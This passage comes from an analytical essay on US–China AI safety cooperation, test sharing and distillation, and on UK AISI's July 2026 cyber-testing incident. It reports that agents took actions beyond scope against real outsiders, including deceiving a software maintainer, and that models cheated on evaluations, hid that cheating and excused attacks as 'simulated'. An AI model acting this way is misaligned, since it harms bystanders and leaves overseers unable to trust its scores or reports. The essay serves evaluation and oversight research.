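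Test results probably helped make the subject urgent. Officials in both countries had expressed concern about AI-driven attacks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. But the two governments were already discussing AI before that model existed, and Xi spoke in September of continuing a dialogue. They also had a trade truce to maintain and a series of summits ahead, and officials preparing for summits look for things the leaders can agree on. China had a further reason to favour cooperation, since it would presumably face fewer restrictions on chips if the two sides stopped guarding against each other. On this evidence, neither tests nor incidents started the talks, though incidents seem to have determined their only practical result so far.

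### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals work together on AI safety. The work may advance dangerous capabilities generally, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give someone an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. They compared four areas of research and judged evaluations harder to cooperate on than agreed protocols or methods for verifying claims about AI systems. Bessent's "best practices" could fall under evaluations or under protocols, depending on what the two sides exchange. Their reasoning can be applied to three things that the dialogue might attempt:

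| | Advances dangerous capabilities | Helps a rival | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Low, unless developers start training for the tests | High for elicitation, low for statistics and reporting | High for tasks based on real weapons or networks | Low |
| Sharing results | Low | Moderate, since a result shows what is possible | Low for a score, high for full transcripts | Low |
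| Testing together | Low | High if staff see each other's elicitation | High for unreleased models | High, because staff gain access to models and test systems |

Elicitation is the most sensitive part of an evaluation method, because a technique that brings out a model's full hacking ability also makes the model more effective at hacking. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some developers have built one elicitation technique, telling a model to think step by step, into their products. The two governments could still safely exchange much of what the Network has published, including how to report uncertainty, how many attempts to make and how to check transcripts for faults.

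Results are easier to share than most methods. One government could tell the other that a model had passed a certain level of hacking ability without explaining how, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed for developers in 2023. Knowing that the capability exists may spur the recipient to build it too, but would also give it time to prepare.

Joint testing looks like the riskiest option, and much of the risk comes from access to closed models and to each other's systems. The two governments could avoid that risk by testing an open model, such as GLM-5.2 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, which both can already download. They could agree on harmless tasks, run them separately on the same model and compare the scores, as Korea and Singapore did when they tested for data leaks. This would show them how far their methods differ before a dispute over a more dangerous model makes that urgent to know.

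### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. On September 8, 2026, sixteen days before the White House summit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026). In a report released the day after the Shenzhen meeting, the House chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

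It is uncertain how much distillation from American models has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that it may also explain why Kimi K3 was comparatively weak at hacking. This would make sense if American safeguards block most answers about attacks, leaving few for the model to learn from, but the test results alone can't confirm it.

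The dispute makes it hard to separate safety from competition. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, stopping it would lengthen the open-weight lag, which would give defenders more time, and would also protect American companies' revenue. Officials in both countries can therefore be sincere when the Americans call such a measure a safety policy and the Chinese see it as an attempt to hold their industry back.

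The accusation of distillation also makes testing harder. To evaluate a closed American model properly, Chinese testers would have to send it thousands of difficult requests and keep the answers. A company distilling the model does the same, so the American developer could not easily tell the two apart. Sharing transcripts is also a problem, because a record of a model solving hard tasks is good training data. As long as the accusation stands, Washington is unlikely to let Chinese institutions test closed models, and exchanges will probably be limited to scores, general methods and models that both sides can download.

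### Lessons from arms control

Rivals have shared sensitive information before. In the early 1960s, the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because an accidental explosion would have endangered both countries. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A method for keeping an AI agent inside its test environment might be similarly safe to share, if it reveals nothing about the model.

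The START treaties, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons, went further. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how the two countries exchanged data and then checked it with satellites and inspections. Under the first treaty, inspectors monitored certain sites around the clock and examined every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. A commission from both countries met several times a year to resolve disagreements confidentially. The US–China dialogue could copy the commission fairly easily. Two sets of test results will often conflict for innocent reasons, and specialists need somewhere to work out why.

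Arms-control checks are harder to copy for AI. Russia halted inspections under the New START treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the following year. Russia and the United States both promised to keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but each was less able to confirm that the other was doing so. The Biological Weapons Convention never had inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the convention, partly because it might have revealed companies' secrets. American AI developers would raise the same objection.

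Test results for open-weight models are easier to verify because anyone can rerun the tests. When CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score, it verified a Chinese company's claim without an inspector or a treaty. China cannot do the same for Mythos Preview or for models that American companies use only internally, and the United States cannot do it for models that Chinese companies keep to themselves. The two countries could begin by exchanging results for open models, since each side can check the other's figures. Extending the exchange to closed models would require some form of inspection or a willingness to trust the other side's results for its most capable systems.

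## Accidents during testing and models that recognise tests

A government that accepts another government's test results has to trust that the test was sound. In July 2026 AISI reported that models often try to cheat on its hacking tests. A week later it discovered that agents in one of those tests had been acting against real people and organisations.

### The July incident

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs with seven models. On the morning of July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, in ten runs, that went beyond the task and targeted people or organisations outside it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with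 a public software project and deceive a maintainer, but a human reviewer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had prevented harm that no technical barrier would have stopped.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. None of them had escaped from the test environment. AISI had also switched off developers' usual filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the alert came from general security monitoring. In some runs AISI had set up the task wrongly, which led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. That explains part of the behaviour, but some agents did the same with correct instructions. AISI had not told any of them to leave outsiders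 alone, because with earlier models it had not been clear that such an instruction was necessary.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except its hacking tests, in which the agent's task is to break into systems. It had accepted the risk of running those tests without the controls when models were weaker, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

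AISI had also had a warning from an earlier incident, which it described in its report on cheating, published on July 21. Staff had accidentally made an agent's task impossible, and the agent reached outside AISI's systems to try to get into the ones that ran the test. It set off a security alert but did no damage, and AISI tightened its security. Four days after the report appeared, the first of the 19 actions took place in a test that still had open internet access.

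According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These figures are poor estimates of how often the models would do it again. The runs were not independent, because some later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online, and most of the 19 out-of-bounds actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have a 7.5% chance of completing nine without an incident.

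### Disclosure, pause and resumption

AISI published its report on August 4, a week after the discovery. Before that, it notified GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service. AISI also contacted other affected parties, began investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and said it planned to have METR carry out an independent review. OpenAI had earlier disclosed a similar accident, and Anthropic has since counted four of its own, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

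The report named the models, gave the number of runs and described AISI's own mistakes, which is enough for another testing body to check whether it has made the same ones. A government could send similar information through the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September.

AISI also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It committed to tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring that can block actions, and a review of how it designs its tests, including checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the NCSC. On October 1, AISI announced that it had completed the first phase and could resume most testing.

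The pause lasted roughly two months. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would have grown by about a third in that time. The delay was a real drawback for an institute whose results go out of date so quickly, but running the same tests without the changes would have been hard to defend.

An accident can also damage the trust a testing body relies on for access to models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with AISI and had now dropped the request. It is unclear whether the accident had anything to do with the request.

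### Realism and containment

More realistic tests measure a model's dangerous capabilities better, but they can also do more harm. A real attacker can look things up, download tools and contact people. A model that can't do these things in a test may fail for that reason alone, and the tester would then underestimate how dangerous it is. Each kind of access that makes the test more realistic also gives the model another way to affect people who have nothing to do with the test.

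Isolating a model during a test makes its failures harder to interpret, but not its successes. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a completed task proves the system can do at least that much. This is also true in a sealed environment. If a model breaks into a simulated network with no internet access, the tester learns that it has this ability without putting anyone at risk. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with more access. Testers could therefore run every task in isolation first and add access only for the tasks that the model fails, one tool at a time. AISI's new rule is a step towards this, because it requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

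Testers can also choose a setup between a sealed network and the open internet, such as providing local copies of the software an attacker would download or allowing connections to a short list of sites. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to give it credentials that expire quickly, and to rehearse shutting the test down. It also warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

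That warning matters because the easiest fix after July would have been to tell agents what they may not do. AISI's hacking tasks already had rules, and models broke them. In its October follow-up on the incident, AISI (2026) said that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This seems right, because a tester who relies on the model's good behaviour to contain the test is assuming something the test is meant to investigate.

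### Accidents as evidence

The usual complaint about planned demonstrations is that the researchers arranged the result. Lynch, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's blackmail experiment, told Transformer in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team closed off the model's other options until the harmful one was the best it had left. Lynch denied that this told the model what to do, since it could still have recognised the harm and accepted being replaced.

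AISI staff wanted to compare two cyber ranges, not produce deception, and they learned what the agents were doing from an alert. So the objection that worried researchers went looking for a worrying result does not apply. The targets were also real, and an outside company confirmed some of what happened. The July incident is therefore stronger evidence than the trading agent at Bletchley Park for the claim that a model can start deceiving people without anyone suggesting it.

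Nobody designed the incident as an experiment, though, so the 122 runs can't show how much the faulty prompt, open internet access, missing filters and a very persistent model each contributed. The conditions also differed from ordinary use, in which the filters are on, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

The public also hears mostly about tests that go wrong. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. AISI found ten affected runs in 122. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic counted break-ins while AISI counted any action out of bounds, and Anthropic's search missed a fourth case that turned up later. But the gap is too wide for a single rate to describe how often agents go out of bounds. The rate depends on the model, the task and what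 the tester has told the agent.

Accidents are most useful for deciding what to test next. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation in which the agent could not reach real people. Mythos 5 frequently attacked again, and models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently. In September, AISI also reported in its summary of the work that GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of unsanctioned attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. After the accident showed that the behaviour was possible, the simulations let AISI compare models without putting real people at risk.

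AISI's incident doesn't look like publicity, because AISI sells nothing and the accident exposed its own mistakes and interrupted its work. The incident also reflected badly on Anthropic. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. Mixed motives are harder to rule out for the companies' own disclosures, since a story about a model too powerful to contain is good advertising, and sceptics had already accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. But a company can benefit from the publicity and still be describing something that happened.

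AISI's presentation of the incident is more open to criticism. It called this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", which implies that the test had worked. But the test was measuring something else, and AISI discovered the behaviour three days after it began.

### Cheating

Even a safe test can give a wrong score if the model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that breaks the rules or falls outside the task's scope. In a hacking test, for example, a model cheats if it searches the internet for the solution or attacks the software that runs the test.

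AISI had a separate AI model read the reasoning and actions in each run and flag any attempt to cheat. Staff improved this monitor several times and checked it against examples they had found by hand. It still misses some cases, so its counts are minimums. No prompt had encouraged the tested models to cheat.

Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports how often five models tried to cheat, over 475 runs each: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to put down to chance, but the gap between the two Anthropic models is not. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more. A low rate is also limited reassurance, because Mythos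 Preview had the lowest of the five and a later model from the same company took most of the unsanctioned actions in July.

Asking models whether they cheated doesn't work well. They did not consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Reading their written reasoning helps only somewhat, because they often did not mention the cheating there. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

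Cheating that succeeds unnoticed makes a model look more capable than it is, and the score is hard to correct. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, solves 50 honestly and cheats in 11, which is about the average cheating rate for AISI's five models. If every cheat succeeds and nobody notices, the model scores 61%. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives 50%, which may be too low because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly had it kept trying. Excluding those runs gives 50 out of 89, or 56%, but this assumes the model cheats as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, that score would be too high.

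When a model cheats on a test of dangerous capability, the cheating may itself be informative, and testers lose that evidence if they simply delete the run. For example, a model that breaks into the software running the test has shown some skill at hacking, though not the skill the task was meant to measure.

AISI says that its staff read transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. It worries that faster releases will leave outside testers less time for such checks. It also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI, the American centre, has the same problem. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a tool that CAISI built to search its old transcripts for cheating. This is worth doing because officials may still be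 relying on scores that nobody checked at the time.

### Evaluation awareness

A model can also distort a result by recognising that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. A model's score was how often it gave a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a concern for tests of dangerous hacking because most of them use agents.

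Those models are now old. AISI's December 2026 report on monitoring found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Unlike the earlier number, this one doesn't measure how well the model can tell tests from real use, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would also reach 96%. It does show that testers can no longer assume the model hasn't considered that it might be in a test.

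Agents can also learn a lot about their testers from the test environment. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from its other systems, and took some precautions to hide who was running it. According to AISI, the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

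A model that recognises a test can bias the result in either direction. In a capability test, it may hold back, and the tester will then underestimate what it can do. In a propensity test, it may behave better than it would in real use because it infers that it is being watched, or worse if it infers that the scenario isn't real and nobody can get hurt.

In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often gave that last reason, using invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the evaluation. It had reasoned in the same way in July, when the people were real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Its belief that everything was simulated therefore looks at least partly like an excuse rather than an honest mistake, although a model's answer to a direct question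 may differ from whatever guides its actions in the middle of a long task.

The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible advice for agents like this one, since mistaking real people for simulated ones makes a model dangerous. The advice helps less with good behaviour, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test has not shown that it would do so otherwise.

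AISI and Anthropic faced this problem in October. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that the two organisations disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. If training was the cause, the events of July are less likely to recur, but if awareness was, the newer models might behave no better than Mythos 5 when they believe that a task is real. A tester could compare runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't, but a model can suspect a test without writing so.

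Testers respond mainly by removing clues, reading the model's reasoning and, where a developer allows it, examining its internal calculations. Each method has limits. The surest way to stop a model from noticing that its surroundings are artificial is to make them real, but that is how AISI's agents came to reach real people. AISI's December *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. For now, a government reading a reassuring result should ask whether the testers looked for signs that the model had recognised the test, and what they did with any runs that showed such signs.

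### AISI's proposals for best practice

On September 22 the British prime minister told the UN General Assembly that the UK would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out how the institute would contribute. It argued that progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during model development. AISI proposed to identify the technical practices and controls that developers most urgently need and to develop them with industry and other governments' technical bodies. This work could later inform formal technical standards. AISI also listed CAISI, under its new name, as a testing partner.

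AISI wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It is a research organisation inside a ministry and depends on developers for access to unreleased models, so it would struggle to give them orders. It also has reason to be modest after the July incident, because it had been running its riskiest tests with looser network controls than the rest of its work. But agents under development can reach strangers just as AISI's did, and without a requirement, a developer can decline to adopt a control it finds too slow or expensive.

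Voluntary guidance could still have some force if auditors or regulators use it. Under the commitments that six companies signed at the White House in September, an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. If AISI's public guidance on good practice is specific enough to show whether a company has followed it, the auditor, or a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento, could compare those controls with a standard that the company did not write.
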